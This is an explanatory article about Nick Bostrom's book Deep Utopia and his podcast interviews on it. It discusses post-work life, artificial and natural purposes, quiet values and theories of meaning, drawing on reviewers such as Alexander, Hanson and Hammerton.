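# Nick Bostrom on Deep Utopia: his podcast interviews about life after superintelligence

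## On which podcasts did Bostrom discuss Deep Utopia?

In *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (March 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if artificial intelligence turned out as well as possible. He imagines a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, where disease and poverty have ended and machines do every useful job better than a person could. He calls such a world "solved" because its practical problems no longer require human effort.

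Before *Deep Utopia*, most readers knew Bostrom for *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times bestseller about what might happen if AI development went wrong. The book made many people aware of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

He had also introduced many of the terms people use to argue about humanity's long-run future. The biographical note at Clearer Thinking, mathematician Spencer Greenberg's podcast, credits him with four ideas, among others. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The simulation argument, from 2003, holds that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to build detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that could build them choose to, or people like us are almost certainly living in one. Popular accounts tend to keep only the third.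 The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that some future technology would, by default, wreck any civilisation that discovered it. The unilateralist's curse is that when many people can each take some step alone, whoever most overrates it goes ahead, so the step is taken more often than it should be. Some of his recent work concerns digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated minds that might matter morally.

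Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in April 2024, a few weeks after *Deep Utopia* came out. He lamented the closure as "death by bureaucracy", as Al-Sibai recalled in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025). He then founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is principal researcher. He changed jobs midway through his interviews about the book, so some hosts introduce him as an Oxford professor and others do not.

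### The interviews

Bostrom discussed *Deep Utopia* on at least ten podcasts. The interviews overlap a good deal and differ mostly in how much time the host lets the older subject, AI going wrong, take away from the newer one, life after superintelligence.

Robert Wright, who writes on evolution and religion, made his first substantial question whether Bostrom had "flipped on AI doom". They spent less than eight minutes on it, according to the chapter list published with the interview (Nonzero, 2024). They then spent about ten minutes on life in the solved world and nine on whether technology can reach the deepest problems of human nature. The longest chapter, at sixteen minutes, is on meaning, artificial purpose and golf. An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts in order to have the activity of pursuing it, such as getting a golf ball into a hole. Wright closed the main part of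 the conversation with five minutes on virtual reality.

Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, covered a much wider range of subjects. The topics listed for Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?* include the economics of a world without scarcity, the colonisation of the galaxy, why no alien civilisation has shown up, mind uploading, and how anyone would know whether an AI system was sentient. Two other listed topics, the hedonic treadmill and wealth that people value for its rank, bear directly on the book. The hedonic treadmill is people's tendency to get used to improvements and end up about as satisfied as before. Wealth valued for its rank cannot be provided to everyone, even with abundance, since only one person can own the largest yacht.

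The philosophy podcaster Alex O'Connor approached the subject through the dangers of AI, as the title of his interview, *How To Prevent AI Catastrophe* (O'Connor, 2024), suggests. According to its abstract, the conversation covered alignment, AI governance, the possibility of sentient machines, and what would become of human purpose if automation made labour obsolete. The abstract is machine-written, so it is only a rough guide to the questions discussed and can't be relied on for Bostrom's wording. Sam Harris, on *Making Sense*, also moved from failures of alignment to the solved world and what meaning might survive in it.

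Two business podcasts also covered the book. Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, an economist at the Boston Consulting Group, interviewed Bostrom for the BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*. Bostrom described scenarios in which "the economy would be doubling every few months". If a doubling took three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year, whereas at 3 per cent annual growth one doubling takes about 23 years. He also thinks that self-replicating machines may begin to colonise space before hundreds of years have passed. These claims are about how soon a solved world might come and don't address whether life there would be worth having. The marketing writer Mitch Joel covered the book for a general business audience in Six Pixels of Separation's *Nick Bostrom on Life and Meaning in an AI World*.

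The table sets out the eight interviews with hosts from philosophy, science and technology journalism.

| Show | Host | Date | Main questions | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to Truth | Robert Lawrence Kuhn | 2024 | What is the point of human existence if AI makes labour obsolete? | Short description |
| Skeptic | Michael Shermer | 2024 | Post-scarcity, status, mind uploading, AI sentience | List of topics |
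| Nonzero | Robert Wright | Recorded 11 July 2024 | Has Bostrom changed his mind on doom? Can a game supply purpose? | Timed chapter list |
| Big Technology | Alex Kantrowitz | 7 August 2024 | The book's best case, for listeners who follow the industry | Transcript not confirmed |
| Clearer Thinking | Spencer Greenberg | 25 August 2024 | Why is a desirable future hard to picture? What gives life meaning when nothing has to be done? | Full transcript |
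| Within Reason | O'Connor | 1 September 2024 | Alignment, governance, sentience, the end of work | Machine-written abstract |
| Making Sense | Sam Harris | 30 September 2024 | Alignment failure, the solved world, meaning | Transcript not confirmed |
| Johnathan Bi's interviews | Johnathan Bi | March 2025 | What is left for people to do and to value? | Transcript not confirmed |

Clearer Thinking is the best place for a newcomer to start. Greenberg focused the conversation on the book's subject, the search for meaning in what he and Bostrom call a post-instrumental world, where nobody has to do anything as a means to something else. The full transcript is useful because Bostrom thinks aloud. A sentence that sounds like a prediction may be a supposition he is about to drop, and a reader can go back and check. Nathan Labenz liked the interview enough to rerun it on his AI podcast, The Cognitive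 Revolution, as *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, also with a transcript. It is the same recording, so it should not count as a second interview. Wright's interview, from the eleventh minute on, is a good choice for anyone who would rather listen and has only forty minutes.

### The Future of Life Institute Podcast

Bostrom was not the guest on any of the 24 episodes in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's catalogue for 2024. Gus Docker hosts the podcast for the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The show's interests are close to Bostrom's, so people sometimes assume he discussed the book there.

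Docker did discuss related subjects with other guests. The Future of Life Institute's *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power* (2024), an interview with the physician-scientist, was released on 11 July 2024, the day Wright recorded his conversation with Bostrom. Most of it is about who will control AI and what institutions might do about it. Only the last nine minutes or so, under the heading "Imagining utopia", come near Bostrom's theme. The closest match in subject is the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), released exactly a year later, with Anders Sandberg, for many years Bostrom's colleague at Oxford. Sandberg and Docker spend about four minutes on status, post-scarcity and the reshaping of human psychology. The rest of the interview, which lasts more than an hour and a half, covers matters such as waste heat from data centres, the fate of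 markets and governments, and the design of reliable AI systems. Sandberg is mostly concerned with how a civilisation with superintelligence would run, while Bostrom assumes that it runs and asks about the people in it.

In June 2024, the economist Anton Korinek came on the podcast and discussed whether an "industry for nostalgia" might preserve some human work after machines could do it better. In November, the filmmaker Suzy Shepherd discussed *Writing Doom*, her short film about AI risk, and ended with about thirteen minutes on how people will find meaning in an increasingly automated world. The views on utopia in these conversations are those of Javorsky, Sandberg, Shepherd, Korinek or Docker, and are not evidence of what Bostrom thinks.

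### A book in the form of a lecture course

The interviews are more useful for *Deep Utopia* than they would be for most books because its form is unusual. It is closer to a campus novel with a lot of philosophy in it than to a treatise like its predecessor, *Superintelligence*. A fictional professor, also named Bostrom, gives a week of public lectures on life in a solved world. Three listeners, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, attend the lectures and argue about them afterwards. The professor also hands out reading, takes questions from the audience and makes jokes.

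Stories appear between the lectures. In one, a fox named Feodor writes letters about trying to improve the lives of the animals in his forest, who lack nearly everything they would need to build a utopia. In another, a rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation whose sole purpose is to benefit ThermoRex, a portable room heater. The trustees have to work out what that could mean, since a heater has no desires and polishing it does it no obvious good. So they begin to improve it, and eventually they give it a mind.

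The story is funny, but it raises a real problem. If the trustees turn the heater into something that can enjoy its wealth, they may have benefited the heater, or they may have replaced it with somebody else and given the money to the newcomer. The same doubt applies to people. A technology powerful enough to solve every practical problem could presumably also alter human bodies and minds, and if it altered people enough to make them at home in utopia, it would be unclear whether they were still the same people. Because he is writing a story, Bostrom can let the trustees proceed and the reader grow uneasy without taking a side as quickly as an essay would require.

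Bostrom has said that he wanted the book to give readers an experience that would leave them better prepared to deliberate about the future when the time comes, rather than to argue for a thesis. This approach has some merit, because most people formed their ideas of a good life in a world where they had to earn a living and look after one another. A reader given a tidy conclusion about a world without those needs is likely to accept or reject it out of habits that the new circumstances would undo. Spending a week in the company of people who disagree might loosen those habits first.

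It also makes Bostrom's own views hard to identify. When the professor in the lecture hall makes a claim, a critic cannot be sure that Bostrom holds it, and when Tessius raises an objection, Bostrom may consider it decisive or may have included it only to be refuted. A podcast host can ask him which it is. But the conversation then drifts back toward the theses and arguments he was trying to avoid, and the unease that a story like ThermoRex produces tends to fade over an hour of questions and answers. Still, the interviews are the better source for what Bostrom himself believes about a solved world.

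## What is a solved world, and would people in it be idle and bored?

Bostrom told Greenberg (2024) in *The path to utopia* that the present world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia, but that after enough changes of this kind the result stops looking attractive. Greenberg recounted a story, which he wasn't sure was true, about a tribe that believes the afterlife is ordinary life except that the cows give more milk. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife might dream of sweeter fruit, then softer beds, and that if they went on long enough they would arrive at a solved world.

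### From plenty to a plastic world

A solved world starts with abundance. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, which Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes as a place with walls of sausage and a sky that rained cheese. Abundance removes hunger and material want, but some things stay scarce. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* gives land as an example, and housing could absorb much of the new wealth in a rich world that had not yet settled space.

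Next, paid work ends, which removes the need to earn a living and, with it, the pride many people take in being a breadwinner. When the podcaster Jeff Bullas asked about human redundancy in *Philosophy and AI*, Bostrom said that people usually start by thinking about the loss of some jobs and, if they go further, stop at the loss of nearly all of them, including writing poetry and directing films.

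Bostrom describes two further stages. In the post-instrumental condition, people no longer have practical reasons even for unpaid effort, such as exercise and study. In a plastic world, technology can reshape almost anything, including human bodies and minds. People could then choose their feelings directly, without having to do things to feel a certain way.

Both of these steps depend on technological maturity, the state in which people or their machines have developed nearly every technology that physics allows. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom defines it by "a level of control over nature that is close to the maximum" that anyone could achieve. He expects it to follow superintelligence, perhaps quite soon. He told Greenberg that AI isn't strictly necessary, since programmers with unlimited time could write separate software for every task, but that building one system that learns them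 all is much easier.

### Why Keynes was wrong about working hours

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only 15 hours a week. He extrapolated from recent gains in productivity and, by Bostrom's account, expected people to become four to eight times richer. According to The Economist, the average working week in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 today. People also took some of the gains as longer schooling, parental leave and retirement. But "greed has triumphed over sloth", as Bostrom put it to Greenberg, and people spent most of the gains on consumption.

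Part of that spending went on positional goods, which people value because they rank above what others have. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the largest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first needs a still longer one, and this can continue however rich they both become. He gave no estimate of how much consumption is positional, so it is hard to tell how far it explains why people have less leisure than Keynes predicted.

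Bostrom expects something close to full unemployment, even though he accepts that some appetites have no limit. A billionaire who wants a longer yacht will pay whoever can build it best and most cheaply. If machines do everything better and for less, machines will build the yacht. People who want more money won't be able to earn it by helping, because nobody will have a reason to hire them.

The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. He expects more leisure but no mass unemployment, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, since every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. In the same way, people could keep working alongside machines that were better at everything, as long as the machines had more valuable things to do.

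This principle implies that people could find work at some wage, but the wage might be too low to live on. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, reports Bostrom's argument that robots would understand the work better, do it faster and cost less than a worker's food. If the surgeon can run another robot for less than the price of the secretary's lunch, she no longer gains by keeping him. Until machines are that cheap, Cowen could well be right. McCluskey reports that Bostrom is unsure whether automating most human labour, but not all of it, would raise or lower wages. Once machines are that cheap, people would have to live on income from capital and land, which could provide luxury for everyone if enough of it reached them.

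Bostrom allows exceptions where customers care who does the work. He told Bullas that people might still pay extra for a handmade trinket, or prefer to watch human athletes even if robots could run faster. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he suggested priests, prostitutes and politicians. Chess partly supports this, since The Economist notes that interest in the game has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But a few grandmasters can entertain millions of people, so there may not be many such jobs. For now the exceptions hardly matter, because the average working week in rich countries is still much closer to 40 hours than to 15, and Cowen says AI has made him work harder.

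According to McCluskey's summary, Bostrom points out that we already approve of two large groups who don't work, children and the retired. Unemployment looks like failure partly because we associate it with people who need a wage. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom's remedy as a leisure culture, in which education would prepare people for hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts instead of employment. Hammerton finds this persuasive and thinks the book's historical examples help. The comparison with retirement is limited, though, because many retired people are still useful to someone, such as grandchildren they look after or neighbours they help.

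### Getting fit when there is a pill for it

Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem because people could still pursue so many other projects. A woman without a job could spend her free time getting fit, for example. But at technological maturity, Bostrom told Bullas, she could take a pill with the same physical effects as an hour on the cross-trainer, so she would no longer have health or strength as a reason to go to the gym.

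She might answer that she goes to the gym for the feeling of accomplishment. Bostrom gives the similar example of a mountain climber whose feet hurt on the way up and who feels a jolt of joy at the top. In a plastic world, a drug or direct brain stimulation could provide that joy without the climb, and with no side effects or addiction. The woman could still go to the gym, but she would be working an hour for a feeling she could get by pressing a button. Bostrom thinks her effort would "risk seeming pointless".

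The shortcut does not remove every reason. She may value the exercise itself or object to having her mind altered, and in either case the drug is no use to her. Bostrom conceded the second point to Bullas, joking that such people might be stuck producing "little dribbles of pleasure" by chasing a golf ball for ever.

Study would probably remain necessary for longer than exercise. Bostrom explained to Bi that to install knowledge of mathematics directly in someone's brain, a machine would have to read the existing connections between brain cells, perhaps trillions of them, and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that would add the mathematics without damaging other knowledge or altering the person's character, and physically make those changes. He thinks this would require mature superintelligence.

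Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, the hard shell that holds its soft body in shape. Things people have to do, such as paying the rent and brushing their teeth, have always given their lives a similar structure. Losing any one chore would matter little, but he wonders whether anything would still give people's lives structure if all of them went at once, or whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs". The comparison may be more encouraging than he intends, since insects regularly shed their exoskeletons and grow new ones, and people might likewise find new sources of structure.

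Other people's needs are part of this structure. Greenberg mentioned a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, though he said some of her friends felt differently. Bostrom noted that some people are wonderful company while others are tiresome, and imagined designers giving AI companions more of what the first group has. If AI companions became better than friends at listening and giving support, people would lose one of the ordinary ways they matter to each other.

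Greenberg replied that talking to something without consciousness would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom thought people might forget about the question once they were used to the company, much as philosophers who deny that anyone is conscious still get on with their lives. He added that some AI companions might be conscious. His prediction about habits doesn't settle Greenberg's concern about value, because people who stop wondering whether a companion is conscious may still be talking to something that isn't. Bostrom said he wasn't recommending such companions, but wanted to find out whether the "yuck" reaction to them reflects something important or is only the prejudice of people who grew up without them.

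He takes the same approach to parents. Cuthbertson quotes a passage from the book in which a superintelligent AI is so good at raising children that parents who insist on "DIY parenting" do their child slight harm. When Bi objected that most parents would never hand over the whole role, Bostrom largely agreed. He said that even if a robot replaced a parent and nobody noticed, the existing relationship would be gone, and people who care about truth in relationships could count that as a loss. This is a good reason to keep the friends and parents one has, but it offers less to a lonely person who has no friends.

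### Would life stop being interesting?

The Economist introduces Bostrom's problem with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who is immortal and terribly bored in a virtual world he completely controls. Peer gives himself new passions for higher mathematics, opera and eventually table legs. In a plastic world, anyone could cure boredom this way or simply switch the feeling off.

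A more cautious person might keep boredom as a signal and remove only the unpleasantness. Bostrom proposes something similar for pain in a passage McCluskey quotes. An "exoskin" of sensors, too thin to see or feel, would pull a person's hand away from a hot plate without causing pain. James, who reviewed Bostrom's book on Goodreads, compares a boredom signal that isn't unpleasant to a warning light.

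But something still seems wrong with Peer's life. He is fascinated by table legs only because he arranged to be, and he could have made himself just as fascinated by anything else. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, argues that the real worry about utopia is that people might feel happy and full of meaning when their lives did not merit it. Removing boredom wouldn't address that worry, and it could even stop people from noticing that their lives had become dull.

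Bostrom therefore also asks what makes a life objectively interesting. One possible answer is discovery. He jokes in the book that his lectures can't be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one, because a baby learns so much relative to what it already knows. There may also be a limited number of important truths, and a superintelligence could find them quickly. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might save some unsolved mysteries for special occasions, like the last bottles of a rare champagne.

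How soon discoveries run out depends on what counts as one. On the strictest standard James describes, a discovery has to be the first of its kind, and the discoverer has to seek it as a means to something else. Discoveries like that could run out, but most people alive today never make one, and it would be strange to conclude that their lives aren't worth living. Bostrom only needs to show that utopians could live at least as well as these people, even if such discoveries ran out.

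Another possibility is variety. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) recalls that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill was depressed by the thought that the world might run out of music. There is now far more music than anyone could listen to, but a person who lived for a billion years might still get through it. AI artists could keep producing new work, though Bostrom is unsure whether the range of possible art is limited. If it began to run out, he suggests, people could adjust their standards and learn to appreciate finer differences. That could mean becoming more like a trained musician, who hears things in a performance that others miss, or lowering the standard until repetition counted as novelty, which is close to what Peer does.

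Variety also depends on scale. If someone copied a varied planet across a galaxy, the galaxy would be monotonous, but people on each planet would have as much variety as before. Bostrom warned Bullas against confusing the utopia that is most interesting to look at with the one that is best to live in. Some pleasures hardly depend on novelty. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom imagines someone drinking their 162,330th cup of tea on their 200th birthday and suggests that it may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. He writes that even a civilisation that had stopped developing could be like a "living kaleidoscope", with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns.

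This is a reasonable case that life in a solved world needn't be dull, but it relies on comfort and small variations as much as on great discoveries, and may not satisfy readers who want more than that. McCluskey says the discussion convinced him that he was confused about what kind of interestingness he valued.

### Would people like us ever live there?

The economist Robin Hanson finds it hard to care about Bostrom's question. In a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says it is quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings. He would rather know what those beings would do. Bostrom told Bullas that solving the practical problems first was "a big if", and that he was supposing it for the sake of argument. Making that assumption is a legitimate way to study what people value, but it gives no reason to expect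 the scenario to happen.

Hanson also doubts that people in such a future would share Bostrom's values, which Hanson describes as those of "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Other cultures have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, and Bostrom says little about these. McCluskey has a similar objection. He expects his own feelings about purpose to change a great deal if he lives for millions of years, and he thinks Bostrom should have paid more attention to Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose.

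If people's descendants stopped caring about purpose, much of the problem would disappear. Other changes in values could make it worse. If they came to value conquest, for example, a solved world could not satisfy everyone, because conquest, like owning the largest yacht, requires somebody else to lose.

Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. He told Greenberg that our goals depend on our present circumstances, and that life in a solved world might require us to give up some of our values. He thinks we should spend most of our time making sure we get to a good future, but that somebody should probably also ask what we would do there. His reason is that a laboratory, a government or humanity as a whole may one day have to decide what sort of future to aim for. Those decisions could fall to people much like us. This is a good answer to Hanson's lack of interest, though later generations with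 different values might not keep to those decisions.

McCluskey also criticizes how Bostrom handles a problem raised by the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to cancel out gains in wealth. If the population kept growing until each person had barely enough to live on, abundance would end, and the rest of utopia would probably go with it. Settling space would only delay this, because even at the speed of light, the volume settlers can reach grows with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow it. People would have to agree to limit their numbers. According to James's notes, Bostrom thinks new technology could make such agreements either easier or harder to enforce, depending partly on which inventions come first. McCluskey doesn't think Malthus's argument rules out utopia, but he says Bostrom leaves readers unable to judge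 how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be.

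## What could still give life value and purpose?

Bostrom told Greenberg that one could start from "an empty slate" and ask which good things a solved world could add to it. He sets aside the benefit of removing everything that now makes human and animal lives bad, although he thinks this might be reason enough to want such a world. He then adds five goods: pleasure, experience texture, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose, and purposes that come from ties to other people and their traditions. According to Cuthbertson, the book presents them as "five rings of defence" against futility. Each answers an objection to a life that has only the earlier goods.

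### Pleasure, and something to take pleasure in

Pleasure comes first because a plastic world could supply so much of it. Bostrom told Greenberg that pleasure is an "intellectually uninteresting and trite" answer but "might ultimately be the most important single thing". Most people quickly dismiss the idea, picturing a drug addict on a dirty mattress, but he thinks many of them would change their minds if they could try what technology would eventually offer.

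Alexander summarises the book's reason for distrusting our disgust at engineered bliss. The closest things we have to it are drugs and pornography, which are tawdry, but engineered bliss needn't be. He imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise, feeling the joy they felt when their first child was born, mixed with Einstein's excitement at the first hints of relativity.

Bostrom's prediction that people would change their minds is weak evidence, though. People who try heroin may also come to want it more than anything else, but that doesn't show heroin is good for them. Still, people who have never felt anything like the pleasure he describes are in a poor position to say it is worth little.

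Greenberg said that pleasure appeals to people more when it is linked to something bigger, such as awe at a beautiful work of art. Bostrom's second good, experience texture, addresses this concern because it is the content of an experience beyond its pleasantness. People could take pleasure in seeing beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. Bostrom compares this to a traditional idea of heaven, in which people contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result.

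People could also become better at appreciating things. Alexander suggests that technology could give readers the refinement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, or let them enjoy art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. He says many scholars already spend their lives appreciating great books, and nobody thinks those lives are meaningless. But scholars also teach and write, so appreciation isn't all they do.

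### Why golfers don't carry the ball

Someone who contemplates beautiful things all day still isn't doing anything, so Bostrom adds autotelic activity, which is activity worth doing for its own sake. For example, people can enjoy and value dancing without using it to achieve anything else.

Many activities need a goal, however. Nobody can play golf without trying to get the ball into the hole, even though the world is no better off when it goes in. Bostrom therefore adds artificial purposes, such as the goal in golf.

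Bostrom argues that such goals could survive in a solved world, even though a machine could easily put the ball into all 18 holes. A golfer wants to get the ball there herself, using a golf club. If she only wanted it in the holes, she could carry it round the course and drop it in, or send a robot to do so. Because the rule against carrying the ball is part of her goal, even a better robot couldn't achieve that goal for her. Alexander makes the same point about Everest: people can already hire a helicopter to the summit, but everyone knows this is cheating.

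In a plastic world, the rules would have to be much stricter, covering the golfer's body and mind as well as her equipment. If she could have a perfect swing installed in her brain overnight, the game would be nearly as pointless as if she carried the ball to the hole.

Alexander doubts that sport could survive this. He argues that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands the biology or the training behind it. If a computer could work out from people's genes and training plans exactly how much they would lift in two years, a few people with the best genes would compete to follow the plan perfectly, and one would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If athletes could buy robot bodies, the richest would win. Even defining an unfair advantage would be hard.

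Bostrom's account of golf is part of a reply. Players could agree to use randomly chosen bodies and not to look at the predictions, which would be no stranger than agreeing not to carry the ball. The book also briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, an idea Alexander likes. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could not be rescued by machines and might die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changed her mind while dying, a question Bostrom doesn't address.

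Alexander's objection is serious for elite competition, where much of the interest lies in finding out who is best. It matters less for ordinary play, because two friends who play tennis badly every week would probably carry on even if a computer could forecast the score.

### Reasons that can't be handed to a machine

However good a game of golf is, nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. Some people want a natural purpose, meaning a reason to act that they didn't invent just to have something to do.

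Bostrom's simplest example, which he gave Greenberg, involves two people, A and B. A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes that A would do a certain thing in person. Sending a machine to do it would not fulfill B's wish, so A has a reason to act that he can't delegate, however capable machines become. The reason depends on what B wants, so A didn't make it up.

In a plastic world, A could also trick B into believing that he had done the task, or ask B to have the wish removed. Deception wouldn't work if A cares about what B really wants, because the wish would still be unfulfilled. Removing the wish would release A from the task, but it wouldn't fulfil the wish, and B might have good reasons to keep it.

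Bostrom concedes that the example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions of it are common. Greenberg suggests a wedding speech. An AI might write an excellent one, but the couple could still be disappointed if their friend had put no thought into it. Cuthbertson mentions a gift made by hand to express a feeling for the recipient.

Bostrom says the same of some traditions. People would not keep such a tradition going by building robots to perform its rituals, even if the robots got every detail right. He told Bi that relationships are one of the more plausible remaining sources of purpose, and McCluskey says much of the book is about how social interaction could provide enough of it.

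Bostrom also suggests that people could give their friends purposes by adopting new wishes. Ginevra Davis's review in Arena Magazine, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, lists this "gift of purpose" among the book's proposals. Alexander finds the idea "a little gimmicky". In his version, A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, and alters his own brain if necessary to make the sadness real. B then has to climb it to keep A from being sad, and A has the satisfaction of giving B a purpose.

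B has a real reason to climb Everest, since A will suffer if B stays at home. But it would be simpler for A to drop the pledge, unless the climb is worth doing anyway. Similarly, a town that set fires to give its firefighters something to do would have real fires that somebody should put out. But the scheme would make sense only if the town valued firefighting for its own sake, and then the firefighting would be a dangerous game. If people arrange wishes merely to create purposes, the purposes are artificial again, or close to it.

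The wedding speech is different because the couple want their friend's own words for what they express about the friendship, and would want them even if he already had plenty to do. Purposes like this would be natural even in a solved world. Alexander thinks the book's best examples are religious observance and honouring one's ancestors. People can't have robots go to church for them at Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur. If a hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they could do it.

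However, Alexander doubts that religion would survive, because people with far greater intelligence might find out which religion is true. If none is, religious purposes would disappear, and if one is, worship might lose its faith and mystery and become like doing one's taxes. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs.

Bostrom's comparison with heaven suggests that religion could still give life purpose for believers. Many hope to know God fully one day and don't expect to find it tedious, and they pray to give thanks as well as to ask for things. But if people discovered that no religion was true, many would lose the most important purpose in their lives, and other purposes, such as remembering a grandmother, would do little to replace it.

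Miloš Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values in human life depend on work. A solved world would still have some work if that includes any effort that matters to someone else, such as writing a wedding speech. But people would have almost none left to do if work means growing food, curing the sick and building homes, and speeches and gifts would not fully replace that kind of usefulness.

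These sources of purpose might not fill much time, either. A wedding speech, for example, takes a few evenings to write. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Calum Chace reports Bostrom's view that even parenting could not take up enough of a very long life to give it purpose.

### Quiet values

Bostrom thinks there may be many more reasons to act than we currently notice. He told Greenberg that the stars are still in the sky during the day, but the sun is too bright for us to see them. In the same way, urgent needs such as fighting injustice and preventing pain now keep us from noticing what he calls quiet values. These include upholding traditions, honouring ancestors and giving a beautiful shape to one's life and relationships. If people met all the urgent needs, the quiet values would come into view. Bostrom thinks people in a solved world should also become more sensitive to subtle reasons,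 just as our pupils widen at night to let in more light.

Many of these reasons are aesthetic. A work of art's significance often depends on who made it, why and how, as well as on the finished object. Bostrom suggests that people's lives could become more like works of art, and that they would then have to do many things themselves. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom imagines days that turn out as "little masterpieces".

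Quiet values could sustain a whole life only if they already exist. If people started tending their ancestors' graves only because they had little else to do, that would be another artificial purpose. Bostrom's comparison to the stars doesn't settle whether such values exist, because we can check for stars after dark but haven't yet seen what people would care about if they had no urgent needs.

Quiet values would also have to matter enough to give life value and purpose. They would make up a larger share of people's reasons in a solved world, but that alone wouldn't make them more important than they are now. Similarly, a star looks brighter when our pupils widen but gives out no more light. Bostrom says quiet values might be really important, which is possible, but he doesn't show that they are.

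People would also have to keep caring about these sources of purpose, and Hanson doubts on Overcoming Bias that values like ours would last. Davis argues in Arena Magazine that people living in a plastic world would want to change, and that most of its inhabitants would not be recognisably human. Traditions seem especially vulnerable, because they last only as long as each generation takes them up.

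People who already live with few urgent needs provide a rough test. Alexander describes a stereotypical British aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He says the man is probably happy and that nobody accuses him of living on artificial bliss. This suggests that small things can be enough for a pleasant life, though it is weaker evidence that they are enough for an important one.

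Alexander also suggests politics, which he says Bostrom barely discusses. People in a solved world would still disagree about, for example, whether to allow climbing zones where nobody can call for rescue. An AI could advise them, but if they let it decide, they would no longer be governing themselves. Politics is a better source of natural purpose than most of Bostrom's examples, because the decisions would have serious consequences and nobody would have invented the disagreements to pass the time.

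### Would their lives have meaning?

Bostrom distinguishes purpose from meaning. He described purpose to Greenberg as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. Meaning concerns a person's life as a whole. A keen golfer may have plenty of purpose without having a very meaningful life.

Feeling that life is meaningful isn't enough either. People often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and Alexander points out that a plastic world could easily produce such feelings.

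The book also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of what a meaningful life needs. The theory is objectivist, which means that people can't make their lives meaningful just by deciding that they are. As Chace describes it, a meaningful life improves overall as it goes on, and includes some originality and some help for others. The book contrasts this with subjectivist theories, under which a life might count as meaningful even if it were spent "brawling, stealing, over-eating, drinking and sleeping late", in the words of the legal scholar Richard Posner.

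According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would not be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, as Metz requires, because machines would produce it better. But Bostrom says they could still be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, with better opportunities to do so than we have, and he asks why that wouldn't be enough.

A mother's love for her grown-up children isn't worth less because they are doing well and no longer need her. But most people would say that someone who fed the hungry in a famine had a more meaningful life than someone who admired the relief effort from a distance. Natural purposes would only partly close this gap. A friend who writes a wedding speech, for example, produces something valuable that no machine could, but it is a small thing compared with saving lives.

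Bostrom also has his own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Chace explains that a purpose is encompassing if it absorbs a lot of a person's time and energy, and transcendental if it serves something beyond their everyday life. A nun in a contemplative order might meet both conditions, even if she spends most of her time in prayer. Hammerton says that under this theory people can have meaningful lives without actively producing good, for example by loving and appreciating it.

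In a passage Chace quotes, Bostrom jokes that asking someone the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size. The joke fits an objectivist theory well, because people need different sizes but can still be wrong about their own.

Bostrom suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Among other objections, Hammerton argues that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure, beauty and meaning against each other, so we can't tell whether the exchange is worth it. Hammerton expects Bostrom to reply that he didn't set out to write a technical work on value.

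Bostrom could say more than that, because he told Greenberg that getting rid of everything bad might be reason enough to want a solved world. People often make such comparisons without an exact scale, as when someone gladly gives up an interesting job to be free of constant pain. But this won't persuade anyone who thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for a meaningless life. Hammerton's objection stands because Bostrom has no argument against that view.

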